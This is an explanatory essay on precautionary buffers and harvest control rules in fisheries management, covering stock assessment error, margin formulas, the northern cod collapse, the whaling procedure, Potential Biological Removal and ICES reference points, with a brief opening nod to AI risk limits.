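# Precautionary buffers and scientific-uncertainty control rules in fisheries management, and their use for AI risk limits

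## Fish stocks, assessments and what a limit means

A precautionary buffer, in fisheries management, is a margin between a limit that managers want to avoid and the point at which they act. Managers need this margin because scientists can only estimate how many fish there are and how fast fishing removes them. These estimates are often wrong by tens of per cent, and a manager who aims for an estimated limit will be on the wrong side of the true one about half the time. There are two main ways to set the width of the margin. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, places a more cautious point above each limit on stock size. In the United States, regional fishery management councils cut the permitted catch by an amount that depends on how uncertain the science is and how much risk of overfishing they accept. A harvest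 control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of the stock into a catch or a fishing rate.

Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now set limits on capabilities and risks that they can only estimate, just as fisheries managers can only estimate fish stocks. Whether they can borrow anything from fisheries depends on how the fisheries margins work, and explaining that requires a little biology and one formula.

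### How a stock grows and what fishing does to it

A stock is a group of fish of one species in one area that managers treat as a unit. Its boundary depends as much on jurisdiction as on biology. Cooper's *A Guide to Fisheries Stock Assessment* gives the example of alewives in the Taylor and Lamprey rivers, which are separate populations but belong to the same Gulf of Maine stock.

Next year's number of fish equals this year's, minus the deaths, plus the recruits, meaning the young fish that join the stock. Cooper compares the stock to a bank account that pays 5% interest, where the balance grows if the owner withdraws less than 5% a year and shrinks if the owner withdraws more. Unlike the account's interest rate, however, a stock's growth rate depends on its size. A stock near the largest size its habitat can support runs short of food and space and stops growing. When fishing thins it out,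 the survivors do better. The yearly surplus is therefore small when the stock is near its maximum size or when few fish remain, and largest somewhere in between.

In the simplest model, the surplus is a parabola, rB(1 − B/K), where B is the biomass, K is the most the habitat can carry and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. For an invented stock with K at 400,000 tonnes and r at 0.4, the surplus peaks at 40,000 tonnes a year, when the biomass is half of K. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch the stock can support indefinitely. The biomass at the peak, 200,000 tonnes, is BMSY, and the fishing mortality that keeps the stock there, 0.2, is FMSY.

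Fishing mortality (F) is the rate at which fishing removes fish from a stock. It is an instantaneous rate, like continuously compounded interest, so it differs from the percentage of the stock killed in a year. If fish died from no other cause, fishing at an F of 0.2 would kill 18.1% of a stock in a year, and fishing at an F of 1.0 would kill 63.2%.

Most of the danger of heavy fishing comes from its effect on recruitment, the number of young fish a stock produces. Over a wide range, recruitment barely falls as spawning biomass (SSB), the total weight of mature fish, declines, because fewer eggs also mean less competition among the young. Steepness measures this as the share of unfished recruitment that remains when SSB has dropped to 20% of its unfished level. *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination* (Methot, Karp and colleagues, 2025) cites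 typical values of 0.63 to 0.76, which means a stock that has lost four-fifths of its SSB still produces about two-thirds to three-quarters of its usual young. Below that level, recruitment drops towards zero. Managers get little warning of this drop from recruitment itself, especially since weather and currents make it vary widely from year to year.

At very low numbers, fish may struggle to find mates and so produce fewer recruits per adult. Biologists call this depensation or the Allee effect, and a stock in that condition recovers slowly or not at all. An ICES workshop (2022) raised the possibility that the effect matters more than scientists had thought.

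### From catches and surveys to an estimate

A stock assessment is the statistical model that estimates biomass and fishing mortality. According to NOAA Fisheries' *State of the Science–Stock Assessments* (2025), it uses data on abundance, biology (growth, maturity and natural deaths) and catch. The agency manages more than 500 stocks and completes about 200 assessments a year, so many catch limits are based on an assessment that is several years old or on a simpler method.

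Abundance data usually come from research vessels that tow the same net at the same speed for the same length of time, year after year. The average catch per tow is an index of relative abundance. It can show that the stock has risen or fallen by a tenth, but not whether that tenth is 5,000 tonnes or 5 million. Catch records supply the scale. If boats land 10,000 tonnes, the index drops by 10%, and births balance natural deaths, the stock must have held about 100,000 tonnes. Commercial catch rates are a poorer index because crews go where the fish are. When a shrinking stock contracts into its best habitat, boats working there can report steady catches even as the stock declines.

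The modeller then guesses the starting size of the stock, the number of recruits in each year and the death rates, and computes the index those guesses imply. A computer compares this index with the observed one and adjusts the guesses until the fit stops improving. The fitted model gives estimates of biomass and fishing mortality, which, as Methot and colleagues point out, surveys and catch monitoring do not measure directly.

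### Limits, precautionary points, triggers and targets

Managers judge an estimate by comparing it with reference points. Olson (2016), in *Reference Points*, a brief for the Pew Charitable Trusts, distinguishes three types by their purpose. A limit marks a condition that managers should avoid with very high certainty, and it should be based only on the stock's biology. A target marks the condition they want and may also reflect profits and jobs. A trigger usually sits between the two and prompts action before the limit is reached. Missing a target costs the fishery some income for a few years, but crossing a limit can lead to collapse, so Olson advises a wider gap between target and limit where the science is weaker.

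ICES adds a precautionary point, Bpa, to its biomass limit, Blim. Blim is the spawning biomass below which ICES expects recruitment to suffer. Bpa is far enough above Blim that a stock estimated to be at Bpa is unlikely to actually be below Blim. MSY Btrigger is the biomass below which ICES advises a lower fishing mortality. The values for cod in the western English Channel and southern Celtic Seas, from ICES (2025), and for northern hake, from another ICES advice sheet, show how these points compare.

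| Reference point | Role | Cod | Northern hake (females only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blim | Limit | 4,200 t | 61,563 t |
| Bpa | Precautionary point | 5,800 t | 78,405 t |
| MSY Btrigger | Trigger | 5,800 t | 78,405 t |
| FMSY | Fishing rate that should give MSY | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The cod and hake limits have the same name but are based on quite different kinds of evidence. The cod limit is a low point that ICES picked from the stock's history of spawning biomass, while the hake limit is the bend in a line fitted to recruitment and spawning biomass.

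Bpa and MSY Btrigger have the same value in both columns, as they do for most ICES stocks, but they serve different purposes. Bpa allows for uncertainty about the stock's size. MSY Btrigger should mark the lower edge of the natural fluctuation around BMSY, as defined in *Workshop on ICES reference points (WKREF1)* (Albertsen, Bartolino and colleagues, 2022). According to ClientEarth's *Linking the law to biological reference points used in scientific advice* (2020), ICES usually sets MSY Btrigger at Bpa because finding that edge takes years of fishing at or below FMSY, which few stocks have had.

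### Limits on a state and limits on a rate

Blim is a limit on a state, the amount of fish in the water. FMSY, where managers treat it as a ceiling, is a limit on a rate. American law keeps the two apart with a pair of confusingly similar words. Overfishing means that the fishing rate is above its limit; an overfished stock has biomass below its limit. Either can occur without the other. Georges Bank cod managed both in 2004, by Cooper's account. (The American line for "overfished" normally falls between half of BMSY and BMSY itself, while ICES sets Blim low and without a fixed tie to BMSY. A stock can be overfished in the American sense and still be well clear of anything ICES would call Blim.)

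Managers set limits on both fishing rate and biomass because each covers a weakness of the other. They can roughly control the rate by controlling the boats, but the stock's ability to replace itself depends on its biomass, which they cannot control because it also varies with the weather and with luck in recruitment. A stock can be fished above the rate limit for years without its biomass falling below the trigger. For blue whiting in the north-east Atlantic, ICES (2025) estimates that fishing pressure has exceeded the rate limit, FMSY, since 2014 and that spawning biomass has stayed above the trigger, MSY Btrigger, since 1997. The high fishing pressure has still made the stock more dependent on good recruitment than it would otherwise be.

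The invented stock shows why a short burst of overfishing does much less harm than a collapse. If the fleet doubles its fishing mortality to 0.4 for one year, starting from 200,000 tonnes, biomass falls to about 167,000 tonnes, but the yearly surplus falls only from 40,000 tonnes to 39,000. If fishing then stopped, the stock would return to 200,000 tonnes in ten months. If overfishing instead continues until 20,000 tonnes remain, the surplus falls to 7,600 tonnes, and the stock needs more than seven years of total closure to recover. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the parabola assumes that scarce fish breed at their best rate, which would not be true under depensation. It also assumes that new fish spawn at once, whereas blue whiting take two to seven years to mature.

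American guidelines reflect the difference. Methot and colleagues note that one year over the limit may not harm a stock's long-term yield, and in some circumstances the government may use up to three years of combined data to judge whether overfishing is occurring. Repeated years over the limit can do more harm. In theoretical work cited in FAO's *The Development and Diversity of Reference Points*, Beddington and May found that stocks fluctuate more and take much longer to return to equilibrium once fishing exceeds FMSY.

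### Where the errors come from

*Measurement error* comes from the data. Observers sail on only some of the boats, so scientists must extrapolate the discards of the rest. They also estimate most fish ages from length.

*Model choice* affects an assessment more than an outsider might expect. Analysts have to make assumptions about how many fish die naturally, whether old fish escape the net, and what shape the recruitment curve has. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) compared fifteen assessments of Pacific whiting, which is among the best-studied stocks on the American west coast. The assessments' estimates of spawning biomass in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

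*Estimation error* is the spread that remains within a single model because the data are finite. Assessments usually report this part of the uncertainty, but it is the smaller part. Across 17 west coast stocks, Ralston and colleagues found an average error of 18% within the latest assessment of each stock, against 37% between successive assessments. The shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had one of the two smallest reported errors, 9%, and the largest disagreement between assessments. A model with many fixed assumptions leaves out the uncertainty in those assumptions, so its interval may be narrow only because the modeller has assumed a lot.

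*Forecast error* arises because a catch limit is set for a future year. The further ahead the projection runs, the more of the stock consists of recruits whose numbers come from the model rather than from surveys. Methot and colleagues explain that, as a result, a fleet can stay within its catch limit and a later assessment can still find that it was overfishing.

*Implementation error* is the gap between the catch that managers allow and the catch that boats take, and a better survey doesn't reduce it. Caddy and Mahon (1995), in *Reference points for fisheries management*, thought the overexploitation of the world's fisheries came from a mismatch between the precision of assessment and the precision of management, which would make implementation error the most worrying kind.

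### The arithmetic of a margin

Scientists usually treat the error in a biomass estimate as log-normal, which means that it multiplies the true value. An estimate of double the true value is therefore as likely as an estimate of half, and no estimate can fall below zero. Sigma is the standard deviation of the error on a logarithmic scale. When sigma is small, it approximates the typical error as a fraction of the true value, so a sigma of 0.2 means an error of roughly 20%.

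Suppose that an assessment puts a stock at E tonnes and the limit is L. If the estimate is unbiased and nothing else is known about the stock, the true biomass is E × exp(sigma × Z), where Z follows the standard normal distribution. It lies below the limit whenever Z is less than −ln(E/L)/sigma. For a 5% chance of that, the normal distribution gives a cut-off of −1.645, and solving for E yields

E = L × exp(1.645 × sigma).

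In general the margin is exp(z × sigma), where z depends only on the probability that managers accept. With a limit of 100,000 tonnes, a sigma of 0.2 and a 5% probability, the factor is exp(0.329), or about 1.39, and the precautionary point is 139,000 tonnes. The cod stock in the table has a ratio of 1.38 between Bpa and Blim, which matches this calculation apart from rounding. The hake ratio of 1.27 implies a sigma of about 0.15. For a ceiling on catch, managers divide by the same factor, so an overfishing limit of 100,000 tonnes would become 72,000. American councils use this version and call the accepted probability P*.

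The precautionary point depends on both the accepted risk and sigma. At a sigma of 0.2, accepting a 25% risk instead of 5% lowers the point to 114,000 tonnes, and accepting 50% removes the margin altogether. Sigma has by far the larger effect, though people argue about it less in public. At a 5% risk, the 18% error that Ralston and colleagues found within assessments would put the point at about 134,000 tonnes, while the 37% they found between assessments, which corresponds to a sigma of 0.36, puts it at 181,000. A manager who demanded a 1% risk but used a sigma of 0.2 would set the point at 159,000 tonnes, a thinner margin than that of a manager who accepted 5% but used a sigma of 0.36.

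The formula also treats the limit as known, though Blim is an estimate too, and it assumes that assessments are as likely to be too high as too low. Some assessments have a retrospective bias, in which each new assessment revises the earlier figures in the same direction. If an assessment runs 39% too high, a stock assessed at 139,000 tonnes has a corrected central estimate of 100,000 tonnes and a one in two chance of already being below the limit.

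## From a single target to limits with a margin (to 1996)

Before the 1990s most fisheries had no such margin. Managers aimed for a single number, the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), and took the estimate of it at face value. Fishery commissions used MSY as a target through the 1960s and 1970s, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). MSY is also the only technical reference point in the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gave coastal states rights over the fish within 200 nautical miles of their shores. The convention obliges those states to keep stocks at levels that can produce MSY, with some allowance for environmental and economic factors.

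### Why MSY was a poor thing to aim at

Overestimating a stock's MSY can do much more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. The invented stock of the previous section has an MSY of 40,000 tonnes at a biomass of 200,000 tonnes. If scientists overestimate the MSY by 20%, the fleet takes 48,000 tonnes every year. The stock can't produce that much at any biomass, so it shrinks, its surplus shrinks too, and no fish are left after about thirteen years. If scientists instead underestimate the MSY by 20%, the fleet takes 32,000 tonnes a year, the stock settles at 289,000 tonnes, and the fishery forgoes a fifth of its possible catch.

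Catching the MSY every year would have been unsafe even if the estimate were perfect. If one poor year reduces the stock to 180,000 tonnes, the surplus drops to 39,600 tonnes a year, and a fleet that keeps taking 40,000 will wipe out the stock in 45 years. Real stocks have many poor years. In 1976 the fisheries scientist Doubleday, quoted by FAO, warned that trying to take the MSY every year from a fluctuating stock "leads to disaster".

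Missing a target fishing rate does less harm than missing a target tonnage. Fishing the invented stock forever at an F of 0.24, when FMSY is 0.2, leaves 160,000 tonnes of fish and a yearly catch only 4% below the maximum. But this holds only if managers can estimate the stock each year and adjust the catch to match. FAO thought that few fisheries could estimate, to within 20%, the effort that gives MSY. A fishery that overshoots is left with fewer age groups, so its catch comes to depend on good recruitment.

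New fisheries also tended to grow beyond what their stocks could support. Early catch rates are high because boats are fishing a stock that built up before anyone fished it. Those catches lead owners to buy more boats, and governments then struggle to shrink the fleet to a sustainable size. Scientists also cannot locate the top of the yield curve in advance. They learn its shape from the decline in catches after fishing passes the peak, so managers who aim for the peak usually have to exceed it before they can identify it.

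Some scientists responded by proposing lower targets. Doubleday proposed two-thirds of the effort that gives MSY, which was supposed to yield about 80% of the MSY (the parabola gives 89%) at much less risk of collapse. Gulland and Boerema had proposed F0.1 in 1973, the fishing rate at which a little more fishing adds only a tenth as much to the yield from each recruit as it would in an unfished stock. Canada often used F0.1 to set quotas off its east coast. F0.1 was fairly cautious, but converting a rate into a quota requires an estimate of how many fish there are.

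### The northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. An international commission began setting catch quotas in the north-west Atlantic in 1970, but it overestimated both the number of cod and how fast the stock grew, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*. The harvestable biomass fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977. Canada then extended its waters to 200 miles and took over management of most of the stock.

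Canadian government scientists repeated the mistake. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* describes a report on the government's estimates that the Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned in 1986 or 1987. The report suggested that the Department of Fisheries and Oceans was overestimating the remaining cod by more than 100%. After the association sued, the department reviewed its own work and confirmed the finding in 1989. Scientists then recommended cutting quotas by half, but the federal government ignored them.

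Halving the quota would have been less drastic than it sounds. Suppose managers intend to take 18% of a stock in a year, which corresponds to an F of 0.2, but the assessment shows twice as many fish as there are. Their quota would take 36% of the real stock, an F of about 0.45. Halving the quota would restore the intended rate but add no margin. The 1.39-fold margin calculated earlier would not have covered the error either, because a stock assessed at 1.39 times the limit would really be 30% below it. To cover a doubling at the same 5% risk, managers would need a sigma of 0.42, which is larger than the one implied by the disagreement between successive assessments on the American west coast.

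FAO's *Uncertainty and Risk*, a chapter of Caddy and Mahon's guide, describes an analysis published in 1992 in which Restrepo and colleagues tried to quantify the uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations with all the sources of error they knew of, to see what quota for 1991 would keep fishing mortality at its 1990 level. The results ranged from 170,000 to 260,000 tonnes. Raising the quota from 210,000 to 215,000 tonnes doubled the risk of exceeding the 1990 rate. The analysis was careful, but it measured the wrong risk, because the 1990 rate may already have been far too high. An error shared by all 1,000 runs also would not have widened the range.

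The government closed the fishery in July 1992. By then, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia, the spawning biomass had fallen to about 1% of its earlier level. Owens reports in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* that the closure put 30,000 people out of work. The moratorium lasted until 2024.

Once a generation of fish has passed through a fishery, the catches show fairly well how many fish there were, so scientists can check the estimate they made when those fish were young. FAO reports that the two figures differed substantially in a number of assessments, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Nobody fully understood why, but possible causes included misreported catches, boats that had become better at finding fish, and the assumption that natural mortality stays constant. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, pointed out that an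 optimistic assessment raises this year's quota, and that an optimistic long-term forecast also encourages people to build more boats than the stock can support.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the final collapse was due to fishing. The Independent's *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* finds wide agreement that overfishing caused the decline of the 1960s and 1970s, but competing explanations for the early 1990s. Rose and Walters argued in 2019 that the department had underestimated fishing's role and overestimated starvation and environmental change. Owens describes modelling, based on five centuries of fishing records, which suggests that the fishery could have survived if managers had taken a longer view decades earlier. The dispute matters less than one might expect for the width of a margin, because even if the environment killed cod that the assessments still counted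 as alive, the estimates were too high and the fleet should have slowed down.

### What the texts of 1995 asked for

While Canada was closing its cod fishery, governments were preparing to negotiate over stocks that straddle or migrate across national waters and the high seas. After its first session in 1993, the UN conference on these stocks asked FAO for a paper on reference points, and Caddy and Mahon's guide grew out of that paper. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a working group in the spring of 1994 drew on FAO's papers to write the technical guidelines that became Annex II of the resulting treaty.

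Article 6 of the Fish Stocks Agreement, which a United Nations conference adopted that August (United Nations, 1995), requires states to be more cautious when information is "uncertain, unreliable or inadequate". They may not use a lack of science as a reason to postpone conservation measures. This rule was aimed at an existing practice, as Caddy and Mahon mention cases in which managers had put off action because scientists had not reached a consensus. States must also decide in advance what they will do if a stock crosses a reference point, and act without delay if it does.

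Annex II separates limits from targets. The risk of exceeding a limit should be "very low", while a fishery should not exceed its target on average. The fishing mortality that produces MSY becomes the minimum standard for a limit. Managers had aimed for that level since the 1960s, but now they were to stay below it. The corresponding biomass could serve as a goal for rebuilding depleted stocks.

Scientists at the Atlantic tuna commission noted that the change might conflict with the commission's founding treaty, which implies that FMSY is the target. They decided to run simulations for each stock, and FAO reported that the commission had therefore not yet chosen its limits.

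The Agreement also covers stocks about which little is known. States must set provisional reference points, if necessary by analogy with similar, better-known stocks, and monitor the fishery more closely until they can revise them. In a new fishery, they must adopt cautious catch and effort limits early and keep them until they have enough data to judge how fishing affects the stock. The precautionary article applies inside national waters as well as on the high seas, but only to shared and migratory stocks.

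The FAO Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries, adopted by FAO's members in October 1995, extends much the same approach to all fisheries. It differs mostly in legal force, since it is voluntary and uses "should" where the treaty uses "shall". Under the Code, states should not wait for adequate science before acting, and they should allow for uncertainty about the size and productivity of stocks. The North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission (NAMMCO, 2021) lists both the Code and the Agreement as sources of guidelines on target and limit points.

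Neither text gives a number for "very low", though scientists were already suggesting some. In 1993, Francis, writing about New Zealand, proposed calling a level of fishing safe if it kept spawning biomass above 20% of its unfished level at least 90% of the time. In 1994, Mace recommended a probability of no more than 5% of falling below such a floor. Caddy and Mahon acknowledged that any choice of acceptable risk is arbitrary, but thought managers had to make one anyway.

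Their guide is more practical than either text. Managers without good data on a stock could use a rule of thumb from a survey of 91 stocks in Europe and North America, which set the biomass limit at 20% of the unfished level for a stock of average resilience and 30% for one that scientists barely know. The limit itself is therefore higher for a poorly understood stock, even before managers add a buffer. Caddy and Mahon wanted the response at a limit to be automatic, on terms that fishers and managers had negotiated beforehand, and they wanted a separate body with a wider remit to take charge when a stock gets close. In one version, which they compared to a thermostat, evidence of overfishing triggers a cut in fleet effort that lasts until the stock recovers to an agreed level. They had watched managers argue over estimates while stocks declined, and they thought clear, indisputable grounds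 for action mattered more than claims of precision.

### A target placed by probability

To apply the new standard, a manager needs a method for converting an accepted risk into a fishing rate. Caddy and McGarvey published one in 1996. An annex to FAO's guide, *Using an LRP to Set a Risk-Averse Target for Exploitation* (LRP stands for limit reference point), works through the same calculation.

Managers first agree on the limit, L, and on the probability, p, with which they will let next season's fishing mortality exceed it. They also need the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the fishing mortality that results, divided by its mean. If that mortality follows a normal distribution centred on the target, T, its standard deviation is CV × T. The chance of exceeding the limit equals p when L lies z standard deviations above T, where z comes from the normal distribution.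 So L = T + z × CV × T, and therefore

T = L / (1 + z × CV).

With FMSY at 0.6 as the limit, the annex gives these targets.

| Accepted chance of exceeding the limit | CV of 0.25 | CV of 0.5 | CV of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.475 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.365 | 0.26 |

Better data allow more fishing at the same risk. At a 10% risk, a fishery with a CV of 20% can aim for 0.48, while one with a CV of 40% has to aim for 0.40. FAO saw this as the economic value of good statistics, and the prospect of more fishing gave the industry a reason to want them. But FAO thought a CV below 15 to 30% was unlikely even for well-studied fisheries.

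The method is simple because it assumes, like the formula for a biomass margin, that estimates are unbiased and that the limit is known exactly. The estimates for northern cod were biased. If the limit of 0.6 also has a CV of 0.25, and its error is independent, the target of 0.45 carries a 22% risk instead of the intended 10%. Managers would have to lower the target to 0.37 to bring the risk back to 10%. Prager, Porch and colleagues (2003), in *Targets and Limits for Management of Fisheries*, later generalised the method to cover uncertainty in the limit.

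For very low risks, the target depends on the shape of the distribution. With a CV of 0.5 and a 10% risk, normal and log-normal errors both give a target of about 0.37. At a 1% risk, the normal distribution gives 0.28 and the log-normal 0.22. A fishery with thirty years of records has hardly any observations that far out in the tail, so its managers cannot tell which distribution is right.

The probability in Caddy and McGarvey's rule applies to one season. A 10% chance of a breach each year adds up to a 65% chance of at least one breach in ten years if the errors are independent. The rule also treats a fishing mortality of 0.61, which does little harm for a year, the same as one of 1.2. FAO notes that risk in decision theory means expected loss, which depends on both the likelihood of an event and its severity, but the rule controls only the likelihood.

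### The whaling procedure

Whale scientists had instead started by choosing the state they wanted a population to be in many decades later. They then simulated a rule over that period and adjusted it until the simulated populations reached that state.

A rule with a margin had already failed in whaling. The International Whaling Commission's New Management Procedure, from the 1970s, capped the catch at 90% of MSY. According to FAO, the Commission was to cut that catch by a tenth for each 1% the stock fell below the MSY level, and to protect the stock completely once it was 10% below. The cuts were steep and agreed in advance, but the rule required estimates of MSY, and of each stock's size relative to the MSY level, that whale scientists could rarely produce or agree on.

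The replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, requires much less information. Its inputs are past catches and survey estimates of abundance with their standard errors. Fitting a simple population model to these data produces a probability distribution for the catch limit. The procedure takes roughly the 41st percentile of that distribution, so the probability that the proper limit is lower is about 41% under the model.

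Using the 41st percentile adds little caution by itself, since the 50th would add no margin. Most of the caution comes from other parts of the rule. The catch limit is zero for any stock below 54% of its unexploited size, and the fitting gives the survey data far less weight than ordinary statistics would, so the estimates move slowly away from their starting assumptions. Until surveys narrow the range, more than 41% of the distribution of possible catch limits is at zero, so the catch limit is zero.

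The developers set the figure of 41% by adjusting it until the simulations gave the outcome that the Commission had selected, not by judging what risk was acceptable. In the trial they used for tuning, whalers hunt a slow-growing stock that starts near its unexploited size, and after 100 years the median simulated population is 72% of that size. They then checked the rule in many other trials, with biased surveys, under-recorded past catches and changes in the environment. The Commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to set a commercial catch, because its moratorium on commercial whaling remains in force.

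### Potential Biological Removal

American officials borrowed the approach for a different problem, the seals, dolphins and whales that die by accident in fishing gear. In 1994 Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act to require a ceiling on human-caused deaths for every stock, which it called the Potential Biological Removal (PBR). The Act names three components and leaves their values open:

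PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr.

Nmin is a minimum estimate of the population. Rmax is the fastest rate at which the population can grow when animals are scarce, and half of Rmax corresponds to FMSY in the previous section's parabola. Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1.

Congress wanted "reasonable assurance" that a stock was at least as large as Nmin, and somebody had to turn that phrase into a percentile. The National Marine Fisheries Service first proposed the 2.5th. A workshop in La Jolla, California, in June 1994 settled on the 20th, as Barlow, Swartz and colleagues (1995), in *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments*, report. For a log-normal error the formula is

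Nmin = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²)),

where N is the survey estimate and 0.842 is the value of z for the 20th percentile.

If a survey finds 1,000 dolphins with a CV of 0.5, Nmin is 1,000 / exp(0.842 × √(ln 1.25)), or 672. The default Rmax for whales and dolphins is 4% a year, and PBR uses half of that rate, so PBR is 672 × 0.02, or 13.4 animals a year, with a recovery factor of 1, and 6.7 with a factor of 0.5. With a recovery factor of 1, a CV of 0.2 would raise PBR to 16.9, while keeping the CV at 0.5 but using the 2.5th percentile for Nmin would lower it to 7.9.

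The 20th percentile came from simulations by Wade, published in full in 1998. Wade simulated populations from which people killed exactly the PBR, and set two conditions. At least 95% of the populations that started at their most productive size had to be at or above that size after 20 years. At least 95% of those that started at 30% of the habitat's capacity had to recover to their most productive size within 100 years. The 20th percentile met both conditions for whales and dolphins, and also for seals, whose populations can grow by 12% a year.

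An estimate with a one-in-five chance of overstating the population can therefore still give a 95% chance of keeping it healthy, because errors in different surveys are largely independent and an estimate that is too high seldom stays too high for long. This fails when the errors all run in one direction. Wade ran further trials with plausible biases in the data, and a recovery factor of 0.5 was enough to pass them. The percentile covers random error, and the recovery factor covers bias. The workshop insisted on setting the two together, because a stricter value for one allows a looser value for the other. It also wanted to avoid restricting fishing more than the law's goals required.

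Under the workshop's provision for old data, the PBR would fall by 20% a year once a population estimate was more than five years old, reaching zero ten years after the last survey. A fishery that killed dolphins by accident would therefore lose its allowance unless someone surveyed the population again. Barlow and colleagues record that participants saw the incentive to collect better data as one of the scheme's advantages.

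## ICES separates the limit from the precautionary point (1997 to 2009)

The whaling and dolphin rules came from long simulation programmes. ICES advised on more than a hundred fish stocks and needed a method its scientists could apply to many at once. It chose a formula much like Caddy and McGarvey's, which starts from a limit and an accepted probability of crossing it.

According to ICES's history of its advisory committee, from 1991 the committee made firm recommendations only for stocks that were below a "minimum biologically acceptable level" of spawning biomass or likely to fall below it soon. For other stocks, it gave managers a list of options and stated no preference. The minimum level was the biomass below which poor recruitment became more likely for some stocks, and the biomass at which scientists began to worry for others. The new framework had a separate name for each of these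 ideas.

ICES's *Report of the Study Group on the Further Development of the Precautionary Approach* (2003) describes how this happened. In 1997, a study group used the Fish Stocks Agreement and the FAO Code to work out how to define the new points. In 1998, a second group calculated the first values for as many stocks as it could, and the advisory committee adopted them. Further groups met between 2001 and 2003 to correct the results.

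### Two limits and two operational points

The framework starts from Blim, the biomass below which recruitment suffers or, if that has not been observed, the lowest biomass at which the stock's behavior is known. Flim is the fishing mortality that would eventually bring the stock down to Blim. ICES sets Fpa below Flim and Bpa above Blim to allow for error in the assessment.

ICES compared its estimates with Bpa and Fpa, and used the limits mainly to calculate those two points. It described a stock above Bpa and fished below Fpa as "inside safe biological limits". If biomass fell to Bpa, or fishing mortality rose to Fpa, ICES advised less fishing. Keeping to one point did not guarantee keeping to the other. A stock fished at exactly Fpa could still drop below Bpa after a few years of poor recruitment, and ICES would then advise a rate below Fpa.

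ICES insisted that both points were boundaries, not targets, but neither ICES nor the managers it advised had defined any targets, so managers had no other number to aim for. By 2002 one of the study groups wanted targets partly to move stocks away from "cyclical fluctuations around Bpa".

For stocks in reasonable condition, ICES had previously based its advice on keeping fishing mortality unchanged. As soon as the new points took effect, it advised only about 80% of the catch that this would have allowed. At a meeting in 1999, a manager told ICES that governments were committed to a precautionary approach, "but not necessarily to the ICES interpretation". ICES's scientists thought the criticism unfair because governments had adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement three years before the advice changed.

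The managers had a point, though. The advisory committee had written that it was responsible for identifying the limits but would only suggest precautionary points, because the distance between the two depends on how much risk managers will accept. Yet the formula it used already included an accepted risk of 5%.

### Finding the point where recruitment falls

To find Blim, scientists plot the number of recruits each year against the spawning biomass that produced them. They can't see a threshold on most of these plots. One of the study groups looked at plots for 66 stocks and found a possible point of impairment in only 25.

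Segmented regression replaces the eye with two straight lines. It assumes that recruitment, R, rises in proportion to spawning biomass, S, up to a change point, S\*, and is flat beyond it:

R = αS when S is at or below S\*, and R = αS\* when S is above it.

Here α is the number of recruits per tonne of spawners on the sloping part. A computer tries many combinations of α and S\* and keeps the one that brings the logarithms of predicted and observed recruitment closest together. The fitted S\* is the candidate for Blim.

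In an annex to ICES's report, O'Brien and Maxwell of the Lowestoft fisheries laboratory in England applied the method to north-east Arctic saithe, a relative of cod. They had 39 years of data, and the best fit put the change point at 155,000 tonnes. This model reduced the squared error by 11% compared with a flat line at average recruitment. To test whether chance could explain the improvement, they generated artificial records in which recruitment did not depend on biomass and fitted both models to each. The improvement was as large in only 1.6% of these records.

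The bend is therefore probably real, but it explains little about the size of any one year class. The two largest year classes in the record, those of 1989 and 1992, came from 139,000 and 107,000 tonnes of spawners, both below the change point. The smallest came from 281,000 tonnes.

The uncertainty about the change point is also large compared with the margins ICES was using. O'Brien and Maxwell's 80% confidence interval runs from 111,000 to 196,000 tonnes. ICES had set Blim at 89,000 tonnes, the lowest biomass on record, and Bpa at 150,000. If the best fit is right, recruitment starts to fall while the stock is still above Bpa, and at the official Blim it is 43% below the plateau.

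An earlier study group had suggested using the lower end of such an interval as Blim and the upper end as Bpa. The group that met in December 2002 rejected this because the interval measures uncertainty about where the bend is, and the group wanted the gap between Blim and Bpa to cover errors in assessing the stock. It proposed instead to deal with uncertainty about the bend by choosing a cautious value for Blim, if necessary from the upper part of the interval. It left the scientists who assessed each stock to decide how cautious to be.

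The change point can also move as data accumulate. Ibaibarriaga and two colleagues refitted the model for saithe, cod and hake, adding the last ten years of data one year at a time, and found that the estimate could be very sensitive to the years included. The study group concluded that the method suited stocks with more than 30 years of data and a wide range of biomass. Any instability in the assessment also affected the change point.

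Rice and Mashal offered an alternative that assumes no particular shape for the curve. Scientists first define a poor year for recruitment, and the method then estimates the probability of a poor year at each level of biomass, giving more weight to observations at similar biomass. For several Canadian cod stocks, that probability was steady at high biomass and rose quickly once biomass fell below a fairly well-defined point. The drawback is that someone has to define "poor", but ICES's study group observed that every method involves such a decision, and that in many algorithms it is hidden from the user.

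### When the lowest observed biomass has to serve

If the plot has no bend, ICES uses Bloss, the lowest observed spawning biomass, as either Blim or Bpa, depending on the plot's other features.

| What the record shows | What ICES uses |
|---|---|
| Wide range of biomass, recruitment falls at the low end | Change point as Blim |
| Wide range of biomass, no sign of a fall | Bloss as Blim |
| Recruitment rises as biomass declines | Bloss as Bpa |
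| Narrow range of biomass, signs of a fall | Bloss as Blim |
| Narrow range of biomass, no sign of a fall | Bloss as Bpa |

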